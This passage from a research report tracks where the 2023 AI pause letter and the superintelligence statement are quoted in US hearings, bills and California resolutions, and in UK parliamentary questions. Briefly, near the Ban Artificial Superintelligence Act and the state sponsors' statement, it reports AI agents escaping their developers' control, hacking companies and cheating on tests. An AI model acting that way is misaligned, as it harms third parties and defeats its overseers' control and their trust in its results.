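The memorandum is easy to overlook because it follows a report of more than 1,200 pages by another organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy. If GovInfo's text file omits the scanned appendix, a search for "Future of Life Institute" will find only the line in the table of contents, and a search for the letter's title will find nothing, even if the memorandum quotes the letter in full.

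If the memorandum does cite the letter, the words are the organiser's, and Senator Blumenthal only submitted the paper. He submitted papers from a wide range of senders on the same occasion, including an AI company, professional societies and a member of a union at Google's parent company, and is very unlikely to have agreed with all of them.

### Two signatories who did not mention the letter

The subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023 to hear Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter. The Press Herald mentioned the letter as background in its story on the hearing, describing Bengio as the most prominent AI researcher to have signed it. No witness refers to the letter in the transcript, which is in a second volume titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), subtitled *Principles for Regulation*.

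The written testimony of the two signatories does not mention the pause letter either. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, instead quotes the Center for AI Safety's sentence on the risk of extinction and points out that all three of that day's witnesses had signed it. That sentence was probably more useful for his purpose, since it let him present a united panel that included Amodei, the head of an AI company, whereas the pause letter asked companies like Amodei's to stop training their most powerful systems.

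Russell's argument is sometimes close to the letter's. He writes that further development towards general-purpose AI, given the weak safety methods and poor understanding of the time, would probably create unacceptable risk. He also says that a provider must show that its system meets safety criteria before selling it, and adds, "If that's not possible, so be it." A strict regulator could stop a great deal of AI development on that principle. But Russell compares it with the rules for aviation, medicines and nuclear power, which are much older than the letter. He also asks for a reliable way to switch systems off, and credits guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote in 2018.

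In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) calls on governments to ban powerful AI systems that are not convincingly safe. He also proposes strict requirements or bans on developing certain highly advanced AIs "until we have clear evidence of their safety". This is a conditional prohibition like the one in the superintelligence statement, but Bengio proposed it more than two years earlier. If a later bill bans some kind of AI until developers can show that it is safe, the idea could therefore have come from him or from someone else.

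His best argument for waiting is also borrowed. He writes that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off, and he credits the comparison to the journalist Kelsey Piper. The pause letter rests on similar reasoning, but a researcher cannot count his argument as a mention of the letter because he names a different source.

Near the end of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked each witness to name one or at most two things that Congress should do right away. Neither of the two signatories, Russell and Bengio, asked for a pause. Russell asked for a regulatory agency and for systems that behave in unacceptable ways to be taken off the market. Bengio wanted as much money spent on safety as on making AI more capable. Amodei asked for testing and auditing. It isn't clear why Russell and Bengio left out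 the pause, but they may have thought that senators drafting laws had more use for lasting rules than for a six-month stop.

A search for signatories by name would have returned this hearing twice, once for Bengio and once for Russell. A search for Elon Musk would also have returned it, because Russell mentions Musk's chatbot plans in an answer about misinformation.

### What Blumenthal said about a pause

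Blumenthal, the chair, made the only reference to a pause at the July hearing, more than halfway through. Hawley had been criticising AI companies for using badly paid workers in Kenya, and Blumenthal agreed that the jobs should go to Americans, who would need training. He then added that "some of the experts have written that we should pause AI development", but said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

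He was probably talking about the pause letter. He says that the experts had *written* their appeal, he uses the word "pause", and two of the letter's signatories were in the room. But he gives no date, organiser, signatory or length of time, and he could have meant other texts. He had read Russell's written testimony closely enough to quote its story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In that testimony, Russell quotes Geoffrey Hinton's view that companies should not scale up their systems further until they know whether they can control them, and cites the investor Ian Hogarth's article "We must slow down the race to God-like AI".

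Under the rule for unmistakable descriptions, Blumenthal's remark is therefore a near miss and does not count. A looser rule would include it and make the July hearing an entry. The best course is to report the strict total and list the near miss beside it, so that readers who disagree can add it.

If it did count, its purpose code would be "rebuttal", because Blumenthal gives a reason why the pause would fail. He compares AI to the Gold Rush, in which everyone hurries to the gold and there are few law enforcers to prevent crimes. He doesn't say that a pause would be undesirable, and he shares much of the signatories' alarm. In his opening remarks he had called AI development "inexorable" and said that people could condemn or regret it, but it was real. He concluded that the government should regulate the race, since it could not stop it.

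No witness replied to the remark, and Blumenthal went on to ask which countries were closest to the United States in AI. Russell said Britain was the closest competitor. He thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China, whose developers he said had mostly built inferior copies of American systems. He could have used this to defend the letter he had signed, since one of the main objections to a pause was that rivals would use the time to catch up, but he did not make the connection.

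Blumenthal already had his own agenda: licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, independent testing and audits, watermarks for AI-generated content, and a new body to enforce the rules. Evidence from the hearing suggests that these proposals had sources other than the pause letter, although the letter also recommends new regulators, audits and watermarks. Seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House a few days earlier, and Amodei told the senators that watermarking was among them. Blumenthal said that his bill with Hawley on legal liability was based on testimony from earlier hearings.

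### A statement with the hearing's name

On the day of the July hearing, the Future of Life Institute published a comment by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, titled *Oversight of AI Principles for Regulation Statement* (2023). Unlike the witnesses, Aguirre cites the March letter as proof that leading experts want a pause. He also argues that the federal government should have the capability to impose one and claims that the public favours it by five to one.

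The comment's title is almost identical to the hearing's, so the comment could be mistaken for testimony in a list of search results. But Aguirre was not a witness, and the Institute published the comment on its own website. The official volume lists only one additional paper for the record, a *Wall Street Journal* article about the workers in Kenya that Hawley submitted. Aguirre's comment is therefore a campaign document about the hearing and does not count as a mention in Congress.

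The finding that no witness mentioned the letter covers everything the three men said aloud and the written statements of the two signatories, Russell and Bengio. It does not cover Amodei's written statement, which is on pages 40 to 45 of the printed volume. All three prepared statements are in an appendix, and extracting the text of those pages yields little more than page numbers. Russell's and Bengio's statements are available elsewhere in readable form.

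### The forums of 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited company heads, researchers and campaigners to a series of private discussions called the AI Insight Forums. Tegmark submitted a written statement, in which he wrote that the Future of Life Institute "made headlines by publishing an open letter calling for a six-month pause" on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He did not give the letter's title, but his description clearly identifies it.

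It seems fairest to count Tegmark's statement as one entry under a separate heading for forums and leave it out of any total for hearings, so that readers don't think he testified to a committee. At the July hearing, the witnesses took an oath, senators questioned them in public, and the Government Publishing Office printed a transcript. The forums took place behind closed doors and outside the committee system, but a sitting majority leader convened them to prepare legislation, and his Senate website carries the statement.

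The separate heading also helps keep the mentions and the total consistent. A search of GovInfo's hearings for "artificial intelligence" will not return the forums, so counting Tegmark's statement as a mention without adding the other forum statements to the total would inflate the rate.

The purpose code for the passage is "background", because Tegmark is introducing his organisation. A second coder might prefer "warning", because Tegmark also says that the letter "sounded the alarm". The text doesn't fully settle the matter, but the passage as a whole describes the Institute's record, including its work on the Asilomar principles and for the United Nations. If Tegmark asks senators for a pause elsewhere in the statement and cites the letter in support, that would be a second mention in the same entry, with the code "demand".

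Tegmark describes the signatories as "more than 30,000 experts, researchers, industry figures, and other leaders". The number fits the total on the letter's page, but the description is generous because members of the public could also sign. If a senator repeated the description in a speech, the exaggeration would enter the Congressional Record.

*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, on the Institute's website, is a second copy of the same text. The two copies count as one entry, which should cite the copy on the Senate website.

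Bengio also prepared *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) for the forums' 6 December session on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", according to its title page. The subject makes a mention plausible, but the same was true of his July testimony, which contained none.

### Sanders calls for a moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders's Senate speech on AI on 25 February 2026 had much in common with the core statements but did not include either one's title, organiser, date or wording. According to the Congressional Record (2026), he warned that "superintelligent AI" could escape human control and threaten the human race. He cited Hinton, who had signed the superintelligence statement four months earlier, and quoted Musk, who had signed the pause letter. He also announced a bill for a moratorium.

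Sanders's speech is a hard case for the rule on unmistakable descriptions. The moratorium in it is his own proposal, which would stop the building of new data centres. He cites Hinton only for the view, which Hinton had given him in person, that humans could lose control of AI, and he quotes Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs. Because the speech mentions a moratorium and both men, a coder in a hurry could think it meets the rule. The rule should therefore also require the speaker to attribute the demand to the signatories.

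Most of Sanders's evidence comes from people who build or finance AI. Besides Musk, he quotes Amodei, Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft's AI division and OpenAI's charter, mainly on AI replacing human work. He says he wants the chamber to hear from the leaders of this revolution "in their own words". Sceptical colleagues would probably find an investor's admission that his product will eliminate jobs more persuasive than a critic's petition, which may be why Sanders did not need an open letter.

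His case for the moratorium is also much broader than either core statement. He wants time to make sure AI benefits workers, is safe, and doesn't damage the environment or raise electricity bills. He also hopes other countries will use the time to work together on the risks. He shares the pause letter's argument that a halt would give time to make AI safe, but it is only one of several, and he spends far longer on jobs.

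Nobody replied, and the next senator to speak asked for consent to move to routine business.

A month later, Sanders introduced S. 4214, whose findings do mention both statements. He had announced the moratorium before he cited either statement in support of it, which makes it less likely that they gave him the idea. It doesn't rule that out, because he or his staff could have known the statements for years, and a draft of the bill might already have quoted them when he spoke.

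### Located entries

As of 7 October 2026, the count is one entry, from the forums. The floor speech and the parts of the two hearings covered here contain no confirmed mention. The count does not cover other hearings or floor debates, Congressional Research Service reports, forum statements by people who oppose a pause, or Sanders's later speeches and letters. Only his February speech is recent enough to have cited the superintelligence statement, so these records are almost no evidence of how members of Congress use that statement in debate.

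The table also lists the near miss, the unchecked candidates and the Sanders speech, so that nobody has to find and judge them again.

| Date | Document | Whose words | Passage | Purpose code | Reply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Written statement to the AI Insight Forums | Tegmark, invited expert | Describes the open letter, its six-month pause and its 30,000 signatures | Background | Private discussion | Counted, under forums |
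| 25 July 2023 | Judiciary subcommittee hearing, page 28 | Blumenthal, member | "some of the experts have written that we should pause AI development" | Rebuttal, if counted | None | Near miss |
| 15 May 2023 | Memorandum in the record of the 16 May hearing, from page 1459 | Future of Life Institute; Blumenthal submitted it | To be checked | None yet | None yet | Strong candidate |
| 13 May 2023 | Letter in the same record, from page 1466 | Stability AI; Blumenthal submitted it | To be checked | None yet | None yet | Weak candidate |
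| 6 December 2023 | Written statement to the AI Insight Forums | Bengio, invited expert | To be checked | None yet | None yet | Candidate |
| 25 February 2026 | Floor speech, pages S673 and S674 | Sanders, member | Proposes a moratorium on new data centres and cites Hinton on loss of control | None | None | Not a mention |

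## Mentions in the text of bills and resolutions, federal and state

Bills and their accompanying papers contain more mentions than hearings and speeches. The search found five such documents: two bills in Congress, a California resolution and two California committee analyses. All five quote the pause letter, and the two federal bills also quote the superintelligence statement. Two of the five copy their quotations from two of the others, so only three sets of drafters independently chose to quote the letter or the statement. Only the California resolution calls for the pause proposed in the letter, and it never came to a vote.

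### What the drafters of S. 4214 quoted

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) in a floor speech and introduced it a month later, on 25 March 2026. Both quotations are in paragraph (2) of the findings. That paragraph opens with the claim that leading experts and the heads of the major AI companies have called for regulation and "reasonable pauses".

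The U.S. Senate text gives six pieces of evidence for its claim about pauses, and four of them are fairly weak support. Elon Musk would slow AI down if he could. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei would back a pause or a slowdown if others did the same. Sam Altman, writing in 2023, wanted coordination and regulation. Only the pause letter and the superintelligence statement call for a halt outright, so the claim depends heavily on them.

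Finding (2)(E) attributes the letter to "more than 1,000" business leaders, scientists and researchers, although the letter's page shows more than 30,000 signatures. The drafters may have taken the number from March 2023 news reports, or they may have wanted to count only people with relevant expertise.

Sanders's drafters also cut a passage from the middle of their extract. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of a state bill, includes the same part of the letter without the cut. The drafters kept the questions about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, and the line about "unelected tech leaders". They removed the principle that powerful systems should be built only once there is confidence in their effects, the nearest thing to a condition for ending the pause. They also removed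 a quotation from OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increase their computing power.

The remaining text suits Sanders, whose main themes are jobs and the power of technology companies. The extract ends where the letter calls on governments to "institute a moratorium". The bill's next section sets out its own moratorium, which would stop different things from the letter's.

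Finding (2)(F) reproduces the superintelligence statement's demand with both of its conditions, but without a date. It names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and calls the remaining signatories "other technology leaders", which poorly describes a list that included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The drafters left out the signatories' political range, which was arguably the most useful thing about the statement for a bill that would need Republican votes.

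### What S. 4214 would stop

The bill bans building new AI data centres and upgrading existing ones from the date of enactment. The definition covers any facility that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any facility that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment for supplying at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The second test doesn't mention AI, so it could cover a large computing centre that forecasts the weather.

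S. 4214 would restrict data centres rather than the training runs that the pause letter would stop. A company could still begin training a model more powerful than any before it on the day the bill took effect, if it used a data centre it already had. The bill would slow AI over time, because larger models generally need more chips and companies could not add them to existing sites. But it would do so by limiting the supply of computing power for every use, including many that neither core statement objects to.

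The moratorium has no minimum term. It would end only after Congress passed one or more laws that achieve a long list of aims, one of which must expressly end the moratorium. Under those laws, the federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release, and the economic gains would have to benefit workers. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs, and affected communities would have the power to reject them.

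The government's review before release partly resembles the audited safety protocols in the pause letter. Of the superintelligence statement's two conditions, public buy-in has only a loose parallel, a community's right to refuse a data centre, and scientific consensus has none. Even if researchers unanimously agreed that superintelligence was safe, the moratorium would continue if Congress had done nothing about electricity costs. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of its conditions.

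The pause letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and S. 4214 provides for verification. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, and would publish a quarterly report on AI data centres. The bill lists eleven items for those reports, including water use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and financing. None of them covers which models a company is training or what those models can do.

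Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale AI work in any country without comparable laws. "Comparable" refers to the whole package, including the community veto and the union jobs, so probably almost no country would qualify at first. The export controls would continue after the moratorium ended. The sponsors may have been responding to the common objection that a pause would let rivals catch up, but neither core statement asks for export controls.

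The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Sanders introduced it. LegiScan showed no later action at the end of August 2026.

### The House copy

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June 2026, with 14 other Democrats as cosponsors. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and, presumably because of the export controls, to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. LegiScan lists it as the same as the U.S. Senate bill, and it too was still in committee.

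A draft of the House bill dated 4 June has the same findings and operative provisions as the U.S. Senate version. Nobody seems to have revised the findings for the House draft, which is ten weeks later than the Senate bill. Both texts put Musk's fortune at $826,600,000,000 "as of the date of introduction of this Act", and it is very unlikely to have been the same, to the nearest hundred million dollars, on both dates.

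H.R. 9442 still counts as a separate entry, linked to S. 4214 as a companion bill. But the fifteen representatives who signed on to the data-centre moratorium may not have considered the open letter in subparagraph (2)(E), so their support is only weak evidence that they found either statement persuasive.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a measure much closer to the superintelligence statement, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The full text is on Sanders's website, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) links to it. Neither the sponsors' releases nor the news reports give a bill number.

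It is not yet known whether the bill cites the superintelligence statement. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions neither core statement, and neither do the two press releases. This is weak evidence about the bill itself, because a citation would probably appear in the findings, which a press release has little reason to reproduce. The bill therefore remains a candidate until someone checks its text. If it cites the statement, it will be the first bill found that both quotes the call for a prohibition on superintelligence and proposes one.

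The sponsors made their public case with other material. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to their word. It also describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies. A company's own promise is probably more useful here than an open letter, since the company cannot dismiss it as outside opinion. The sponsors also collected endorsements from current AI workers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind.

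The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the introduction. The summary that accompanied the announcement covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have prohibited AI that only matched people at many things, which is well short of what the Future of Life Institute means by superintelligence. By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed the definition to a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This is close to the definition in the Institute's press release, the looser of its two.

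The Institute compares AI with all humans, while the sponsors refer only to "human" performance, which could mean that of an average person or of the best expert. Unlike the statement, the bill also counts a system as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks. The British bill of September 2026 similarly defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do.

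The ban would be permanent regardless of scientific consensus or public support, so Russell's point that the superintelligence statement "is not a ban" would not apply to it.

The bill also contains a separate pause, similar to the one the 2023 letter demanded. It would begin at once and cover advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. In early 2024 a California senator estimated that the largest models had used about that much, so the threshold is near the letter's, which was GPT-4. The drafters may not have taken the number from the letter, because the European Union already used it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

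| Text | What it would stop | Minimum term | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months | No explicit condition; signatories want audited safety protocols in the meantime |
| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | None | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in |
| S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 | Construction and upgrading of AI data centres | None | New laws on product safety, workers and data centres, one of which expressly ends the moratorium |
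| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanent | Nothing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | None | A fully staffed Department of Artificial Intelligence with clear rules |

The pause would end once a new department had hired its staff and published its rules, even if scientists still disagreed about whether anyone could control the systems. Stan explains that a company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The two core statements mention no penalties, but people who broke this law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty.

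The bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Los Angeles Times report describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### AJR 6: a resolution made from the letter

On 4 May 2023, six weeks after the date on the pause letter, a member of the California State Assembly introduced Assembly Joint Resolution 6. In it, the state's legislature would have urged the federal government to impose a moratorium of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The resolution doesn't name the letter or the Future of Life Institute, but a comparison of the letter with the resolution's text in CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023) shows that all ten recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give the resolution's reasons, come from the letter.

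| Part of the argument | Pause letter | AJR 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" | The same sentence, after the same three questions |
| Who should decide | "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" | "These decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" |
| Reply to OpenAI | "We agree. That point is now." | The same words |
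| Main request | "we call on all AI labs to immediately pause" | "urges the United States government to impose an immediate moratorium" |
| Scope of the pause | "public and verifiable, and include all key actors" | Left out |

The resolution's wording is too close to the letter's to be a coincidence. The clearest sign of copying is "We agree", which in the letter is the signatories' response to OpenAI's remark about limiting the growth of computing power. The resolution keeps the phrase, although "we" can only mean the California legislature there, and the legislature had not been discussing the matter with OpenAI. The last recital also keeps the letter's closing pun about enjoying "a long AI summer" instead of rushing into a fall. The official summary contains the phrase "an immediately moratorium", which may be a remnant of the letter's "immediately pause".

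AJR 6 changes the letter's request in three ways. It calls for a government moratorium without first asking for a voluntary pause. It drops the requirement that the pause include all key actors, perhaps because the federal government could not impose a moratorium on laboratories abroad. And while the letter treats a pause mainly as time to write safety protocols, AJR 6 mentions those protocols only in a recital, and its operative part says that the time is for developing "AI governance systems".

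AJR 6 counts as an entry because it quotes the letter at length, even though it doesn't credit it. The rule on unmistakable descriptions applies to paraphrases, and here the wording itself identifies the source. AJR 6 is coded "demand" and is the only document found that puts the letter's central request into its operative part. Readers who think a quotation requires a credit can subtract one from the total.

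The resolution also shows how little text reuse can prove about a legislature. Open States' *AJR 6* (2023) lists one sponsor and no votes, so only one legislator is known to have backed the resolution. The Assembly referred it to its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 11 May 2023, a week after its introduction, and nothing further happened before it failed. Even if it had passed, it would have been a nonbinding request to the federal government.

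Legislators in other states could have introduced the same text as AJR 6, which copies phrases from the letter without naming it. The phrases "unelected tech leaders" and "digital minds that no one" are distinctive enough to use as search terms for such resolutions.

### Seventy sponsors for the Asilomar principles

Five weeks after AJR 6, Assembly Member Josh Hoover introduced ACR 96, the resolution endorsing the same institute's 23 Asilomar AI Principles. It had 52 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors. The Assembly passed it, and the state Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on 23 August 2023. As of April 2024, no later action had been recorded.

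Unlike the pause letters, ACR 96 does not call on anyone to stop anything. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) reproduces the principles in full. Most are aims that few people would oppose, such as safety, privacy and shared prosperity. The strictest calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI that improves or copies itself, but does not specify them. Voting for all 23 would not commit a legislator to supporting any particular AI law.

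ACR 96 was also easy to support because California had already endorsed the same principles. The legislature did so in 2018 by adopting ACR 215, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. AJR 6 would have been a new position. Two resolutions are too few to show how much of the gap between one sponsor and seventy was due to the word "moratorium", the earlier endorsement, or Hoover's skill at finding co-sponsors. But the Institute's name evidently did not prevent ACR 96 from winning support from both parties.

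A search for shared wording could wrongly flag ACR 96 as a mention of the pause letter. ACR 96, AJR 6 and the letter all include the statement from Principle 20 that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". ACR 96 takes it directly from the 2017 principles, so the shared wording is not evidence that Hoover had the letter in mind.

### SB 1047 and its committee analyses

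The pause letter reached many more California legislators through SB 1047, which did not propose a pause. The bill, which state Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of very large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Committee staff write an analysis of each bill for the members who will vote on it, and at least two analyses of SB 1047 quote the letter.

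For a hearing on 2 April 2024, the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the letter in two long paragraphs. They named the Future of Life Institute, reproduced the demand for a six-month pause, and identified Stuart Russell, Musk and Steve Wozniak as signatories. The quotation came after a sentence about the urgency of regulation given the "existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses". The staff followed it with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, and then with a think tank's argument for regulating early.

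The purpose code is "warning", because the staff use the letter as evidence that serious people are worried and never suggest a pause. It is a close call, because the staff go on to write that the need to respond to the potential harms now is "evident". A second coder might reasonably see the letter as part of the case for SB 1047 and choose "demand".

SB 1047 has more in common with the letter's longer-term measures, which the staff did not quote, than with the moratorium. The bill would have created a state office for frontier models, made operators of large computing clusters check their customers, and let the Attorney General sue developers. The version before the Assembly in June also required outside audits from 2028. Because the staff quoted only as far as the moratorium, a member who had read only the analysis would know the letter only as a call for a pause.

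One provision did come close to the pause. The March 2024 version barred a developer from training a very large model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause critical harm. The halt would have applied to one model at a time, with no fixed length, and the developer would have judged the risk. By June this restriction was apparently gone. In the summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the prohibition applies to using or releasing such a model, but no longer to training it.

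The Assembly committee's analysis, written for a hearing on 18 June 2024, reprints the whole passage quoting the pause letter and credits the Senate committee for it. It is a separate entry with the same purpose code, but the Assembly staff otherwise made little use of the letter, which does not appear until page 13. They opened their analysis with a different letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which current and former employees of AI companies had released that month. On page 2 they assure members that the bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold".

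The same committee had received AJR 6 a year earlier and taken no recorded action on it. It was apparently more receptive to the letter's words as background to a moderate bill than as a request.

The Center for AI Safety's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of SB 1047's three official backers, and the Future of Life Institute was not. If the people behind either appeal had direct access to the drafting of the bill, it was more likely those behind the extinction statement. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 and the Assembly later passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

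### The sponsors of the later state laws

Three states have since enacted laws on frontier AI: California with Wiener's SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, five of the laws' lead sponsors published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked the frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework that third parties could verify for pacing AI development.

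The sponsors cite neither core statement, and their wording doesn't identify one, so the document doesn't count as a mention. It still closely resembles the pause letter. Like the letter's signatories, the sponsors address the laboratories first, want them to act at once, and insist on independent verification. But they ask for coordinated pacing, with no minimum term, until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. The phrase "pace the frontier" suggests that they had read *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by AI company employees from five weeks earlier. They cite recent reports of AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked companies as evidence of danger.

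These legislators know how to pass AI laws and had an obvious occasion to cite the 2023 letter, but they did not. They may have thought it was out of date or too closely associated with a complete halt. Bores and colleagues signed as individual lawmakers, and no legislature voted on their text.

The count does not cover the text, sponsors' memoranda or committee analyses of the three laws. California's analyses of SB 53 are the most promising place to look, because Wiener sponsored both bills and staff had reused the passage about the letter once before. The count also leaves out resolutions from other states, apart from Pennsylvania's House Resolution 425, which concerns a moratorium on state laws and mentions neither statement.

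### Located entries

As of 7 October 2026, the five entries contain five mentions of the pause letter and two of the superintelligence statement. The table also lists the unchecked candidate and two documents that someone searching could easily mistake for mentions.

| Date | Document | Place in the text | Core statement | Purpose code | Same measure as the statement? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
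| 4 May 2023 | California AJR 6 | Recitals and operative request, without credit | Pause letter | Demand | Largely; addressed to the federal government | Failed in committee, no recorded vote |
| 2 April 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of California SB 1047 | Staff comments, pages 14 and 15 | Pause letter | Warning | No | Governor vetoed the bill |
| 18 June 2024 | Assembly Privacy Committee analysis of SB 1047 | Staff comments, page 13, copied from the Senate analysis | Pause letter | Warning | No | Governor vetoed the bill |
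| 25 March 2026 | S. 4214 | Findings (2)(E) and (2)(F) | Both | Demand, twice | No; halts data-centre construction | In committee |
| 24 June 2026 | H.R. 9442, companion to S. 4214 | Findings (2)(E) and (2)(F) | Both | Demand, twice | No; halts data-centre construction | In committee |
| 23 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | To be checked | None yet | None yet | Similar, but the ban is permanent | In committee; candidate |
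| 12 June 2023 | California ACR 96 | None | None | None | No; endorses the Asilomar principles | Passed the Assembly, went to a Senate committee; not a mention |
| 3 September 2026 | Joint statement of state sponsors | None | None | None | No; asks for agreed pacing | No vote; not a mention |

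## Mentions in the UK Parliament and other national parliaments

The search found six entries for Westminster and one for speeches, hearings and forums in Congress, but it covered more British debates than American ones. Two of the six are written questions to ministers and four are debates. Four of the six mention the pause letter and two mention the superintelligence statement. Most members who wanted to stop the development of superintelligence made their case without citing either text. When someone did cite one in the recent debates, the minister replied on a different subject.

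### Two written questions in March 2023

Members of both Houses can submit written questions to government departments, which publish their answers. On 30 March 2023, the day after the press reported the pause letter, members submitted two such questions about it.

The Lords question, HL7071, went to the Foreign Office. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that the questioner gave the letter's title and organiser and asked what plans the government had to work with partners at the UN Security Council "to pause the development of advanced AI for six months". The questioner added the Security Council, which the letter doesn't mention. The question also went further than the letter, which called for a pause only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it changed the letter's minimum of six months to a fixed six months.

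The Foreign Office answered on 17 April without mentioning the Security Council or saying whether it supported a pause. It agreed that a collaborative approach to AI risk was fundamental, but said the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". This is only partly right, because the letter names no government but does call on governments to impose a moratorium as a fallback.

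Commons question 177714 asked the science secretary to respond to the letter. Paul Scully, a junior minister, answered the same day in a record with the same title, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said people had questioned "the veracity of some of the signatures" and that some researchers whose work the letter cited had apparently raised concerns. His point about the signatures was fair, since the Future of Life Institute had admitted more than two weeks earlier that some early names were false. But false signatures don't affect whether a pause was a good idea, and Bengio and Russell did sign.

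Both answers include the remark about governments and call collaboration "fundamental to addressing AI risk". Officials in the two departments probably worked from a shared text, so the answers are better read as a single government position.

Scully also claimed that the government was already doing some of what the letter asked. It would set up a central function to monitor future AI risks, which he called "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter". He described the government's work on standards as "in line with efforts to develop shared safety protocols", borrowing the letter's phrase. But the risk function was part of a regulatory plan that the government had published on 29 March, the day the wider public first heard of the letter, so ministers must have settled most of it before they could react. Scully was therefore presenting an existing policy as consistent with the letter,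 and his answer should not be cited as evidence that the letter produced the policy.

Both answers described existing policy and did not commit the government to supporting or opposing a pause. A later minister could have changed that policy without breaking a promise.

Parliament's database lists each question with its answer, so each pair counts as one entry with two mentions, the member's and the minister's. Both questions are coded "enquiry" because neither takes a side. The Foreign Office's answer is coded "background". Scully's answer is harder to code because he doubts the letter in one paragraph and claims to be following it in another. Coders try "rebuttal" first, and that code applies because the researchers' concerns are a reason to doubt the letter's premises. The remark about signatures would not have been enough by itself to justify that code.

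### The Lords debate of July 2023

The Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023, the day before Bengio and Russell testified to the US Senate. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that the narrative around AI "swirls back and forwards". His first example was that "in March more than 1,000 technologists called for a moratorium" (Hansard, 2023). He did not give the letter's title, but the demand, the month and the number identify it. The mention is coded "background" because he was illustrating a change of mood and did not ask for anything. His number comes from the first days of press coverage, as does the one used three years later in S. 4214.

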